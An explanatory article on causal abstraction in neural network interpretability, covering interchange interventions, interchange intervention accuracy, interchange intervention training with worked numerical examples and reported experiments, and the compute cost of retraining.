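# Finding causal structure in neural networks: the cost of retraining and the methods that avoid it

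## What a causal abstraction of a neural network is

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions. Anyone who has the weights can follow every step, but a person learns very little about how the network solves its task from reading several million arithmetic steps. A causal abstraction is a much smaller model, with variables that a person can name, whose behaviour matches the network's even after someone changes the internal states. The idea matters most in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks into readable algorithms. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose it as the common language of that field because researchers can use it to distinguish a faithful account of a network's internals from a plausible one that only fits the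 outputs.

### A network as a structural causal model

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from the values of others. If the rules contain no loops, the inputs determine all the other variables. A trained network already fits this definition, with its inputs, the activations of its internal units and its outputs as the variables. The rule for a unit is the part of the forward computation that produces its activation, typically a weighted sum of earlier activations followed by a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

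A network small enough to check by hand comes from Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They wrote down, weight by weight, a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. Each digit enters through a block of ten input units, with a one in the position that stands for the digit and zeros elsewhere. Three hidden units and an output unit follow:

- H1 = x + y
- H2 = z
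- H3 = x + y
- output = H1 + H2

H3 computes the same sum as H1, but its weight into the output is zero, so it affects nothing.

A causal abstraction of a neural network describes causes within the network's computation, not causes in the outside world. In weather science or medicine, a causal model is a guess about a reality that nobody can inspect in full. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) points out that with a neural network, the detailed model is perfectly known, and it is a computational model trained for some task rather than an approximation of the truth about the world. A causal abstraction of a network that predicts heart disease would therefore explain how the network arrives at its predictions. It would not show whether cholesterol causes heart disease, and the network's predictions may be wrong about that.

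Because the whole computation is accessible, a researcher can also change any part of it. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant. On the input (1, 2, 3), each of the three hidden units has the value 3, and the output is 6. Setting H1 to 9 changes the output to 12, and the output no longer depends on x or y. A soft intervention gives the variable a new rule. If the rule for H1 changes from "x + y" to "x", H1 takes the value 1 and the output falls to 4, but H1 still depends on x. (A hard intervention is a soft one whose new rule is a constant.) Both interventions change a run of the network without changing its stored weights.

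### The alignment map and the commuting condition

A person asked to add three numbers might add the first two and then add the third. The hypothesis that the network does the same can be written as a second, smaller causal model, called the high-level model. It has the inputs x, y and z, an intermediate sum S = x + y, a copy C = z, and a total T = S + C.

To compare the two models, a researcher first needs a rule that says which internal states of the network stand for which variables of the high-level model. This rule is called the alignment map, or the state map τ in the formal theory. In its simplest form, it sorts the network's units into groups, assigns one group to each high-level variable, and translates the group's activations into a value of that variable. For the adding network, H1 is assigned to S, H2 to C, the output unit to T, and each block of ten input units to one digit.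 H3 goes into a leftover group that the map ignores. The map need not cover every state. Ten binary units have 1,024 possible settings, but only ten of these stand for a digit, so the other 1,014 have no translation.

The intervention map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. For example, setting H1 to 9 in the network becomes setting S to 9 in the high-level model. ω covers only interventions on whole groups, so setting just three of the ten units in an input block has no translation.

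With both maps in place, the requirement fits on one line. Write N for the network and M for the high-level model. For every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(N under i) = M under ω(i)

where "N under i" means the values that all the network's variables take once the intervention is in place. In words, intervening on the network and then abstracting must give the same result as abstracting the intervention and then carrying it out on the high-level model. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe this as two routes from the low level to the high level that end at the same place, and mathematicians say that the two routes commute.

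Suppose an intervention feeds in (1, 2, 3) and sets H1 to 9. The network then runs with H1 = 9 and H2 = 3 and outputs 12, and the alignment map translates these values into S = 9, C = 3, T = 12. We get the same result if we first use the intervention map to translate the intervention into "S = 9" on the same input, then run the high-level model, which computes C = 3 and T = 12.

They do not always agree, even for a variable that looks sensible. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) give the example of total cholesterol, which doctors once treated as a cause of heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. One diet can raise the total through LDL and another through HDL, with different consequences, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect. As a result, studies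 of it contradicted one another. The sum S in the adding network does not have this problem, because 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 lead to the same total once z is fixed.

### One interchange intervention, with numbers

In a network written by hand, anyone can see that a 9 in H1 means a sum of nine. But in a trained network, the state that represents nine might be a vector of several hundred numbers, and nobody knows in advance which vector it is. An interchange intervention removes the need to know by taking the state from another run of the same network. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records some internal state. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, the base, and replaces the original state with the recorded one.

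Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), as in the example of Geiger and colleagues (2021). In the high-level model, S is 9 on the source, and putting that value into the base run gives T = 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, H1 is 9 on the source, and putting that value into the base run also gives 12, so the models match. Without the swap, the base gives 6 and the source gives 15. Only a computation that combines the first two digits of the source with the third digit of the base gives 12.

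The same swap for each hidden unit in turn gives this:

| Unit swapped | Value on base | Value on source | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| H2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| H3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

All three units hold a 3 on the base input, but the swaps have different effects on the output. H1 behaves as S should, and H2 behaves as C should (1 + 2 + 6 is 9). H3 holds the right number, but the output doesn't depend on it.

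The hypothesis about H1 requires the network and the high-level model to give the same output after a swap for every ordered pair of base and source, so one successful swap is only partial evidence. The 1,000 possible inputs give a million such pairs, and this network matches the model on all of them. Real networks almost never match on every pair, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of interchange interventions, drawn from a stated distribution, after which the two outputs agree. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy.

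With digits drawn uniformly, IIA for S is 100% at H1 and 6.7% at H3. It is above zero at H3 because a swap that has no effect still counts as correct when the two inputs happen to have the same x + y. This accidental agreement is far more common on tasks with only two or three possible labels, so it is useful to look separately at the pairs where the swap should change the output, as Geiger and colleagues (2021) did in their experiments on language.

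IIA is weaker than the commuting condition in two ways. It compares only outputs, whereas the condition covers every variable of the high-level model. It is also an average, so an IIA of 99% can coexist with a complete failure on some rare kind of input. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives an earlier graded notion that takes the largest mismatch over all the interventions, which would expose such a failure.

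### Why correct outputs, probes and attribution scores are not enough

Geiger and colleagues (2021) use a second network that adds three digits in an appendix. It also has three hidden units, G1 = x + y, G2 = x + y + z and G3 = z, but its output depends only on G2. Like the first network, it is correct on all 1,000 inputs, so testing outputs cannot tell the two apart. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), swapping G1 leaves the output at 6 and swapping G2 changes it to 15. No swap of whole hidden units produces the 12 that the hypothesis requires, because the network doesn't use x + y as an intermediate step. According to a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, trained models can also have perfect behavioural accuracy and imperfect IIA.

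A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read some quantity off an internal state. Success shows that the state contains the information, but not that the network uses it, because probes only measure correlation. For example, a probe reads x + y perfectly from G1, and from H3 in the first network, although neither unit has any influence on the output.

The difference also shows up in a network that nobody designed by hand. Geiger and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contained tricky combinations of "every", "some", "no" and "not", and a tree-shaped logical procedure had generated the labels. BERT reached 88.5% on the test set, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM, an older kind of network. This suggested that BERT had learned something like the tree. One step in the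 tree works out how the object phrases of the two sentences relate to each other, and probes found that relation at nearly every location the researchers tested in BERT. Interchange interventions picked out only a few locations, the best of which was in the fourth layer, above the position of an adjective. Even there, the abstraction held only on a subset of the 1,000 examples they sampled, so Geiger and colleagues claim a partial match. For the LSTM, the subsets were much smaller.

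Attribution methods come closer, because they do measure causal influence. Integrated gradients, a widely used method, takes the slope of the output with respect to a unit, averages it along a straight path from a baseline (usually zero) to the unit's actual value, and multiplies by the distance travelled. In the first adding network on the input (1, 2, 3), this correctly gives H3 a score of 0. But H1 and H2 each get a score of 3, which doesn't show that one holds the sum of the first two digits and the other holds the third digit. Geiger and colleagues (2021) make the same point with a network that adds four numbers, and note that this isn't a flaw in integrated gradients. A single score per unit can measure how much the unit contributes, but not what it represents or what the network combines it with.

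### From exact transformations to neural networks

The theory of causal abstraction predates its application to neural networks. The idea of grouping many small variables into a few large ones goes back at least to Simon and Ando in 1961, and the modern version starts with Rubenstein and colleagues. They asked when two causal models, such as one of gas molecules and one of temperature and pressure, describe the same system. Their answer was the exact transformation, which consists of a state map and an intervention map. Intervening in the detailed model and then mapping the resulting state to the simpler model must give every outcome the same probability as mapping the intervention first and applying it in the simpler model. They also required the intervention map to preserve order, so that if a researcher can add a second intervention to a first in the detailed model, the corresponding interventions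 can be combined the same way in the simpler one.

Beckers and Halpern found this definition too permissive. In one of their examples, two completely unrelated models are exact transformations of each other, because the only intervention allowed is doing nothing and all the probability is on one starting condition, which leaves almost no way for the models to differ. Testing an abstraction of a network on only a handful of inputs carries a milder form of the same risk. In another example, a model where one variable causes a second and a model where the two are independent count as transformations of each other, because the definition lets the intervention map be chosen separately from the state map. In this case, the state map leaves everything unchanged, but the intervention map does not.

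They fixed this by dropping the probabilities and deriving the intervention map from the state map, so the intervention map can no longer be chosen for convenience. They then defined stricter versions. In a strong abstraction, every intervention on the high-level model has a counterpart in the low-level model. In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable also has its own separate group of low-level variables, as S has H1. They conjectured that the two notions coincide, apart from some minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) offers examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, which is evidence against the conjecture.

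The 2021 paper on BERT turned constructive abstraction into an experimental method for neural networks, with interchange interventions as the test. The method is limited by its use of separate groups of units, because trained networks often store a quantity across many units that also store other things. Geiger and colleagues (2025) give a small example in which two binary inputs are stored across two units, along axes tilted by 20 degrees. Neither unit holds either input on its own, but rotating the coordinates back recovers both. Their version of the theory allows such a change of coordinates before the alignment. It also allows a more general kind of intervention that edits a unit's existing rule instead of discarding it.

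This extra freedom can produce misleading matches. In the second adding network, a researcher could choose G1 and the difference G2 − G1 as new coordinates and align them with S and C. Every interchange intervention would then match even though G1 is idle, so a high IIA under a flexible alignment map should be interpreted with care. The theory has not settled this issue, among others. Lorenz and Tull, who recast many of the existing definitions in category theory, note that researchers have no unified formalism for causal abstraction and no consensus about which notion suits which situation.

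### Verifying, discovering and inducing

Rubenstein and colleagues close by noting that these definitions involve three objects (the detailed model, the simple model and the map between them), and that one can fix any two and ask what the third must be like. For neural networks, this distinguishes tasks that are easy to confuse because they all end with reporting an IIA.

Verification tests whether the interventions match for a given network, high-level model and alignment map. The swap with (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) was an example of verification. A failure refutes only that combination of model and map. For example, someone who tested H3 as the location of S would get a poor score and might conclude that the first network does not use x + y, even though it does so at H1.

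In discovery, the researcher is given a network and usually has a high-level model in mind, but has to find where in the network the model's variables might be. The Stanford AI Lab calls the number of candidate locations, counting parts and combinations of internal states, "astronomically large", and its post describes using probes and attribution scores to narrow the search. Using them this way is reasonable because later interventions will catch a wrong guess. Even a narrowed search takes computing time. For BERT, Geiger and colleagues (2021) paired 14 high-level variables with 11 layers, and each of the 154 combinations took an average of 1.15 hours of computing, or about 177 hours in all. A harder form of discovery starts without a high-level model, so the researcher also has to come up with the variables and rules.

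In induction, the researcher instead fixes the high-level model and the alignment map and changes the network's weights until the interventions match, as in interchange intervention training. For the adding network, this would mean training it to give correct sums on ordinary inputs and also to output 12 when the state from (4, 5, 6) replaces the one from (1, 2, 3) at the chosen place. The researcher doesn't have to search for S, having decided in advance where it will be. But a high IIA at the end describes only the retrained network and does not show how the original network did its sums.

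## How training can give a network a chosen causal structure

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced interchange intervention training (IIT), the standard method of induction, in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. IIT uses the swaps that serve as tests in verification as training examples. The high-level model's output is the label, and gradient descent changes the network's weights to bring its output closer to that label.

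### The training step

Suppose we want a network with 100 hidden units to add three digits, and we want it to compute x + y on the way. One round of training goes like this:

1. Choose a high-level model. Here it is the one from the adding example, in which S stands for x + y.
2. Assign its variables to parts of the network. We might decide that the first 50 hidden units will stand for S. Nothing in those units has to represent a sum yet.
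3. Draw a base and a source, such as (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and carry out the swap of S in the high-level model, which gives 12 as before.
4. Carry out the same swap in the network. Run it on the source, copy the activations of the 50 units, and run it on the base with the copied activations in place. An untrained network might output 7.
5. Measure the error between 7 and 12, update the weights by gradient descent, and repeat with other pairs.

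To write this as a loss, let M(b, V ← s) be the output of the high-level model on the base b when its variable V has the value it takes on the source s. Let N(b, U ← s) be the output of the network on b when U, the group of units that stands for V, has its activations from s. Then

L = Σ Loss( M(b, V ← s), N(b, U ← s) )

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of base and source. "Loss" can be any ordinary loss function, such as cross-entropy, which grows as the network puts less probability on the right answer. When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the sum already includes the ordinary task. Researchers often add the task loss again as a separate term so that they can choose its weight. If the high-level model has several intermediate variables, each one gets its own sum.

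A large dataset has too many pairs to run them all, so training uses a sample, and the choice of pairs affects the result. Swapping S teaches the network little if the two inputs have the same x + y. For an experiment on pairs of sentences, Geiger and colleagues (2022) drew 20 sources for each of 50,000 base examples and tried to ensure that half of the swaps would have an effect.

The swap also changes how the gradient flows. Above the swap, there is only one computation, so each weight gets one gradient contribution, as in normal training. Below it, the network has run twice, once on the source to produce the swapped units u and once on the base to produce the rest of the layer, r. The two runs share the same weights. By the chain rule, a weight w below the swap therefore receives

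∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂u)(∂u/∂w on the source) + (∂L/∂r)(∂r/∂w on the base)

The source term pushes the network to put x + y into the 50 chosen units, and the base term pushes it to keep z in the other units. The source term exists only if the copied activations stay connected to the source run that produced them. A researcher who is only testing a network can treat those activations as constants. In *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions on neural networks, the user switches on gradients for the model to train it this way.

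### A two-unit network before and after one update

Geiger and colleagues (2022) illustrate the method with a network that decides whether two inputs, p and q, are both true. It uses 1 for true and 0 for false:

- H1 = 0.45p + 0.05q
- H2 = 0.05p + 0.5q
- score = H1 + H2 − 1

A positive score means "true". The score is −1 for (0, 0), −0.45 for (0, 1), −0.5 for (1, 0) and 0.05 for (1, 1), so the network is right on all four inputs.

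The high-level model has the variables V1 = p and V2 = q, and outputs "true" when both are true. H1 stands for V1 and H2 for V2. Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and with two variables to swap, that gives 32 aligned interventions. The network gets 26 of them right, so its IIA is 81.25%. These are the six failures, for which the high-level model always outputs "true":

| Variable swapped | Base (p, q) | Source (p, q) | H1 | H2 | Score before the update | Score after it |
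|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| V1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.18 |
| V1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 |
| V2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| V2 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 |
| V2 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.18 |

(H1 and H2 are the activations before the update. A score of exactly zero counts as "false". If it counted as "true", only two swaps would fail.)

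The failures come from how the network gets (1, 1) right. The two large weights add up to 0.95, and the total passes the threshold of 1 only because each hidden unit also gets 0.05 from the other input. In the high-level model, V1 depends on p alone, so it shouldn't matter whether q was true in the run that V1 came from. But if q was false, the missing 0.05 changes the network's answer. No ordinary input produces any of the states in the table, so training on more ordinary examples would never directly expose the mistake.

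One update on the swap with base (0, 1) and source (1, 0) repairs all six. The new weights are:

- H1 = 0.5012p + 0.05q
- H2 = 0.05p + 0.5512q
- score = 1.0231·H1 + 1.0256·H2 − 0.9488

These numbers match a single step of gradient descent on the logistic loss with a learning rate of 0.1. A score of −0.05 corresponds to a 48.75% probability of "true", which is 0.5125 short of certainty, and a tenth of that is 0.0512. The bias, the weight on p in H1 and the weight on q in H2 each rise by 0.0512. The output weights rise by 0.0512 times the activations they multiply, which were 0.45 and 0.5. The two small weights of 0.05 don't move, because q is 0 in the source and p is 0 in the base. (No weight here feeds both hidden units, so the double contribution does not show up in this network.)

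With the new weights, all six swaps have positive scores. The highest score among the swaps that should give "false" is −0.28, so all 32 interventions now match and IIA is 100%. The network still answers correctly on the four ordinary inputs. Each hidden unit still responds slightly to the other input, but the network no longer depends on this response.

### What zero loss guarantees

If the IIT loss is zero, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. This can be proved when the loss function is never negative and equals zero only when the network's output translates into the high-level model's output. The IIT loss sums this function over every base and every source, so the sum can be zero only if every term is zero. The two outputs then agree for every base and every source, as causal abstraction requires.

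The converse is false. The repaired network passes all 32 interventions, but on the hardest swaps it gives "true" a probability of only 53%, so its loss is well above zero. Training can therefore succeed even though cross-entropy never reaches zero for any finite score. But the guarantee requires zero loss, so it never strictly applies to a network trained with cross-entropy. In practice, the evidence that training has worked is the IIA on held-out pairs, the same kind of evidence used to verify any other network.

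Even a loss of exactly zero would cover only the interventions in the sum. If the training swaps one variable at a time, the proof does not cover swapping two together. It also does not cover interventions on units that stand for no variable.

### The experiments of 2022

Geiger and colleagues (2022) tested IIT on three tasks and compared it with two other ways of using the same high-level model. In multi-task training, small classifiers read each variable's value from the units that are supposed to hold it, and their errors also change the network's weights. This lets a probe read the information at the chosen place but doesn't force the network to use it. Data augmentation changes only the inputs. The researchers recombine parts of existing inputs and use the high-level model to label the results.

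The first task, MNIST pointer-value retrieval, uses a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit points to one of the others, and the answer is the digit it points to: top right for 0 to 3, bottom left for 4 to 6, and bottom right for 7 to 9. The training set never has certain digits in certain places (1, 2 or 3 in the top right, for example), so a network that memorises combinations will fail the test. The network was ResNet18, a standard image classifier. The researchers divided an early layer into quadrants and assigned each one to the digit in the corresponding part of the image. These are the percentages on the test set:

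| Training | Accuracy | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 0.00 | 20.50 |
| Data augmentation | 90.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT | 93.93 | 94.85 |
| IIT and multi-task | 96.01 | 96.64 |
| IIT without swaps between quadrants | 0.09 | 16.88 |

The last row matters for interpreting the others. In the successful runs, the researchers allowed swaps between different quadrants, so the state for a 2 in the bottom left could go into the top right, where the training images never had a 2. Without these swaps, IIT did almost as badly as standard training. Data augmentation, which moves digits between quadrants in the image itself, came within about three points of IIT with the swaps. Much of the improvement on this task therefore probably comes from showing the network the missing combinations, whether in the input or in a layer just above it.

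ReaSCAN is a navigation task in which a network reads a command such as "walk to the small red circle", looks at a grid and outputs a sequence of moves. The network combined a convolutional part for the grid with LSTMs for the command and the moves. The researchers assigned three slices of one internal vector to the target's size, colour and shape, and the two halves of another to the vertical and horizontal distance. They then tested it on commands and routes that it had not met in training: yellow squares, small cylinders, targets to the south-west, and routes of 11 to 13 moves after training on at most 10. Each cell gives the accuracy and then the IIA, in per cent:

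| Training | New colour | New size | New direction | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0 / 44.3 | 41.7 / 35.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 5.7 / 0.3 |
| Multi-task | 76.9 / 68.4 | 39.5 / 45.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 9.1 / 0.2 |
| IIT | 74.1 / 70.6 | 65.7 / 65.2 | 0.3 / 5.2 | 10.2 / 4.8 |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.4 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 75.3 | 14.7 / 11.8 | 25.8 / 8.5 |

Combining IIT with multi-task training did best in every case, but on new directions and lengths the high-level model still failed to predict the network most of the time. A network can therefore have the chosen structure on its training inputs but not on others.

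The third task, MQNLI, uses tricky combinations of "every", "some", "no" and "not". Earlier interchange interventions had found only a partial match in BERT on this task. The researchers fine-tuned BERT so that the states above the verb of the first sentence would hold the relation between the two verb phrases, including their objects. When they placed this variable in layer 6 or later, both accuracy and IIA came close to 100%. Accuracy was lower when they placed it in the first few layers. Data augmentation gave perfect accuracy but very low IIA. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that training on interventions changes a network's internals in a way that training on well-chosen inputs does not.

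In all three experiments, the researchers knew the correct high-level model in advance because a program had generated the labels. They also had to choose the location carefully. Layers near the output did not work for ResNet18, and location had a large effect on performance in the ReaSCAN experiments. With IIT, researchers do not have to search a finished network, but they may still have to try several alignments before one trains well.

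### Characters, glucose and networks with known answers

Language models usually read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the input doesn't show how a token is spelled. In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used IIT to teach the small T5 model which characters its tokens contain. They gave each character its own slice of 16 numbers in an encoder layer. When the task is to reverse a string, they might take "abc" as the base and "def" as the source, and copy the slice for "d" into the slice for "c". The right output is then "dba" instead of "cba". Swapping between positions teaches the model to represent a "d" the same way wherever it occurs.

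Knowing where each character is also helped with tokens that the model had not met in training. The researchers averaged the slices for each letter over many examples and wrote these averages into the model's states for the new word. On unscrambling words with unfamiliar tokens, accuracy rose from 2.91% to 72.63%. On reversing them it rose from 0.25% to 28.01%, but ByT5, a model that reads single characters, reached 99.09%. IIT helped more in relation to ByT5 on correcting spelling errors where the right correction depends on the sentence. There, the trained model got 46.55%, up from 36.59%, while ByT5 got 33.66%. (GPT-3, which was far larger, got 78.40% from prompting alone.)

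In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) used a simulator of type 1 diabetes as their high-level model. The US Food and Drug Administration has accepted this simulator as a substitute for some preclinical trials. It tracks 13 quantities, such as the glucose in the intestine and the insulin in the liver. They built a network with one module for each quantity, connected the modules the way the quantities are connected in the simulator, and trained the network to predict blood sugar 30 to 120 minutes after breakfast. On 30 simulated patients, average errors were lower with IIT than with standard training at all four time points, but the results overlapped, and the sample was too small for a significance test. Published models did better at most of the time points where a comparison was possible.

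The loss did not reach zero either, so the abstraction was only partial. Because each module has its own part of the loss, Esponera and Cinà could see that the modules for glucose in the blood plasma and tissues matched the simulator least well. They had also removed some feedback loops from the simulator so that it would fit the method. When they restored the loops, none of the networks they tried improved on every measure at every time point. A risk with IIT is that if the high-level model is wrong, training gives the network the wrong structure, and a high IIA does not reveal the error.

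In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used the method to build test cases for interpretability research. Many methods are meant to find the circuit behind a behaviour, and testing them requires networks whose circuits are already known. A tool called Tracr can compile a short program into a transformer, but most of the transformer's weights are zero, unlike in a trained network. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the compiled transformers as high-level models and trained new transformers to match them. Of the 86 networks in the collection, 85 come from Tracr programs and one implements a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2 for completing a sentence with the right person's name.

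Ordinary IIT is not enough for this purpose, because it never intervenes on the units that stand for no variable, and these unaligned units can still influence the output. Suppose a three-unit network should compute 3x + 2. If the aligned unit computes 3x + 2 and the other two add x and −x to the output, the extra terms cancel on every normal run and in every aligned swap. The network gets a perfect IIA, but swapping only one of the unaligned units changes the output. Gupta and colleagues found such influence in the transformers they trained with ordinary IIT. Their stricter version also swaps each unaligned unit's state with its state on another input during training, and adds a loss term that penalises the network if the output is no longer correct for the base input.

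The researchers trained the 16 main networks until they reached 100% IIA on validation data and swapping leftover units never changed the output on that data. They then used the networks to compare five methods of finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one by one and measures the effect, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over units. An earlier comparison on circuits that people had identified by hand had not shown which of the two was better. The known answers are slightly uncertain, because some leftover units did affect the output when the researchers set them to zero instead of swapping them. The networks also have unusually small gradients, possibly because they were trained to 100%, which may put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Each network is also small and carries out only one algorithm, so a method that does well on them could still fail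 on a large language model.

### Why researchers chose to retrain

A search through a trained network can fail because the network has no clean version of the hypothesis, and a better search would not fix that. In the two-unit network, for example, H1 is the obvious place for p, but the network gets the right answers partly through a leak between the units. BERT after data augmentation may be another example, since it solved the task perfectly but had very low IIA. The researchers tested only some locations, though, so the relation they were looking for could still be elsewhere in the network. IIT avoids this uncertainty because the researcher picks the location and trains the network until the interventions match there.

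Training on outputs alone does not control which causal structure a network learns. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives a recent example with language models that report on their own internal states, such as the activation of a neuron. After fine-tuning on outputs alone, the reports tracked the true values on ordinary runs but often failed to do so when researchers intervened to change those values. Adding interventions to the training closed most of this gap.

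IIT requires the researcher to supply the hypothesis, so it can put a known algorithm into a network but can't reveal one that nobody has thought of. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) contrasts this reliance on a supplied hypothesis with its own approach, in which a network has to infer how its parts function from the effects of interventions.

### The explanation of a different network

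The main objection to using IIT to explain a trained network is that IIT changes the network. The resulting explanation applies to the retrained network, and the original may work differently.

This can happen even when the change is small, as in the two-unit network. Under the high-level model, combining H1 from (1, 0) with H2 from (0, 1) should give "true". The original network gives "false", and the updated one gives "true". So the explanation is wrong about the original network but right about the updated one, even though no weight moved by much more than 0.05 and both networks give the same output on every ordinary input. Starting from the original weights and checking that the behaviour stays the same is therefore not enough to answer the objection.

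Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, faces the same problem with a different kind of training, which adapts language models so that a behaviour runs through fewer connections. The adapted model learns to match the original's output probabilities, but Senthil Kumar notes that this "constrains outputs, not internals". He therefore compared the result on the name-completion task with the circuit that earlier researchers had mapped. Of the 24 attention heads in the condensed circuit, 17 had a documented role. This is some evidence of continuity with the original model, but the comparison was possible only because others had already studied that model.

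Another response is to leave the original model alone and train a second one to imitate it. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) adapts IIT to train a stand-in that mimics a black-box model on texts and altered versions of them, and assigns each concept a chosen part of the stand-in's hidden state. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to write explanations for a frozen classifier of images and text. The system includes a copy of the classifier's final layers, and the IIT loss trains this copy to respond to swaps of neurons as the original does. The frozen network supplies the labels, which in ordinary IIT come from the high-level model.

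In both cases, training achieves only an approximate match with the original. In *CAuSE*, the explanation a person reads may also omit information that keeps the copy accurate, because the copied layers receive the language model's numerical outputs and not the finished sentence. The language model learns its wording from explanations that people wrote, because nobody has a record of the classifier's actual reasons.

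For some purposes the objection doesn't matter. Gupta and colleagues wanted networks with known circuits, so there was no original to be faithful to. The trained glucose model is itself the product, so what matters is whether it predicts well and follows the physiology. A company that can replace its old network with a retrained one that works equally well needs to explain only the new one from then on. The objection also doesn't matter for other networks that researchers train to be readable, such as transformers with most of their weights held at zero. IIT can also show that an architecture can carry out an algorithm, whether or not networks normally learn it.

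Retraining is a problem when the question is about a network that already exists. Someone who wants to know what algorithms ordinary training produces can't find out by training networks to use a particular one. And if a bank used a network to refuse a loan and then explained a retrained version, the applicant would only learn how a different network makes decisions.

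## What retraining costs, and what "without retraining" means

Even if a researcher is content to explain the retrained network, retraining takes computation at every training step, requires data with counterfactual labels, and may reduce performance on the task. Each additional hypothesis or location the researcher tries needs its own training run.

### The cost of one training step

Let an ordinary training step, which runs one example forward through the network and the gradients back again, cost one unit. Suppose a researcher uses IIT with a swap a fraction f of the way up the network. The source has to run only as far as the swap, which costs f. The base has to run all the way to the output, which costs 1. The gradients return along the same paths, so the interchange loss costs about 1 + f units. The ordinary task loss needs a normal run and adds one more:

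cost of a step ≈ 1 + (1 + f) = 2 + f

A swap halfway up the network therefore makes each step take about 2.5 times as much compute as ordinary training. This rough estimate counts only the passes through the network, but the high-level model is usually so small that running it adds almost nothing. Below the swap, the base run is the same with and without the intervention, so code that computes this part only once lowers the total to twice that of ordinary training, wherever the swap is. The stricter training that Gupta and colleagues used for their test networks takes more compute because it adds a second swapped run for the units that stand for no variable. With both swaps at the same height, a step takes about 3 + 2f times as much compute as ordinary training, where f is the fraction of the network below the swap.

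### A worked estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model

The next figures are rule-of-thumb estimates, not measurements. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes about twice as many. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 14 billion operations per token to run and 42 billion to train. Suppose that we use a million pairs, as in the sentence-pair experiment of Geiger and colleagues (2022), and that each input is 100 tokens long. Suppose also that the work runs on an H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, at about 40% of its top speed.

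| Work on the model | Operations | H100 time |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass over 1,000 calibration examples | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 3.5 seconds |
| Forward and backward pass over the same examples | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | 11 seconds |
| 10,000 test swaps halfway up, with no training | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 53 seconds |
| IIT on a million pairs, with the swap halfway up | 1.05 × 10¹⁹ | 7.3 hours |
| Ordinary training from scratch on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | 58,000 hours |

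IIT takes 7,500 times as much compute as the forward pass over the calibration set, because it uses 1,000 times as many examples and 7.5 times as much compute on each. The ratio therefore depends heavily on how much data each method needs. If 10,000 pairs were enough for IIT, it would fall to 75. A calibration pass doesn't establish an abstraction by itself, so the comparison should also include the compute for its test swaps.

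At this size, an IIT run takes seven hours on one chip, which is probably not a serious obstacle if the researcher already has a good hypothesis and knows where in the network to put it. Computing time becomes an obstacle when the researcher has to try many combinations. The 2021 study of BERT tested 154 pairings of a variable with a layer, and an IIT run for each would take about 1,100 hours on this model. Memory is also a problem. Training with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for this model, while running the model takes about 14 GB. An H100 has 80 GB, so training would need several chips.

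### Labels and lost performance

A computer can generate counterfactual labels automatically if the high-level model is a program that accepts the raw inputs. In the adding task, for example, it can calculate the right answer to any swap. Labelling ordinary text is harder. To train a network so that one group of units stands for "the customer is annoyed", someone has to decide whether the customer is annoyed in each message, and what the output should be if that value changes. If the rule for the output is wrong, the labels will be wrong too, and more computing won't fix them.

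Retraining doesn't always make a network worse at its task, and in the 2022 experiments IIT often made it better. Constraints that affect the whole network tend to reduce performance more.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models in which most of the weights are zero, without choosing a high-level model in advance. They reasoned that if each neuron has only a few connections, the network has less room to spread a concept over many units, and a person can trace what it does.

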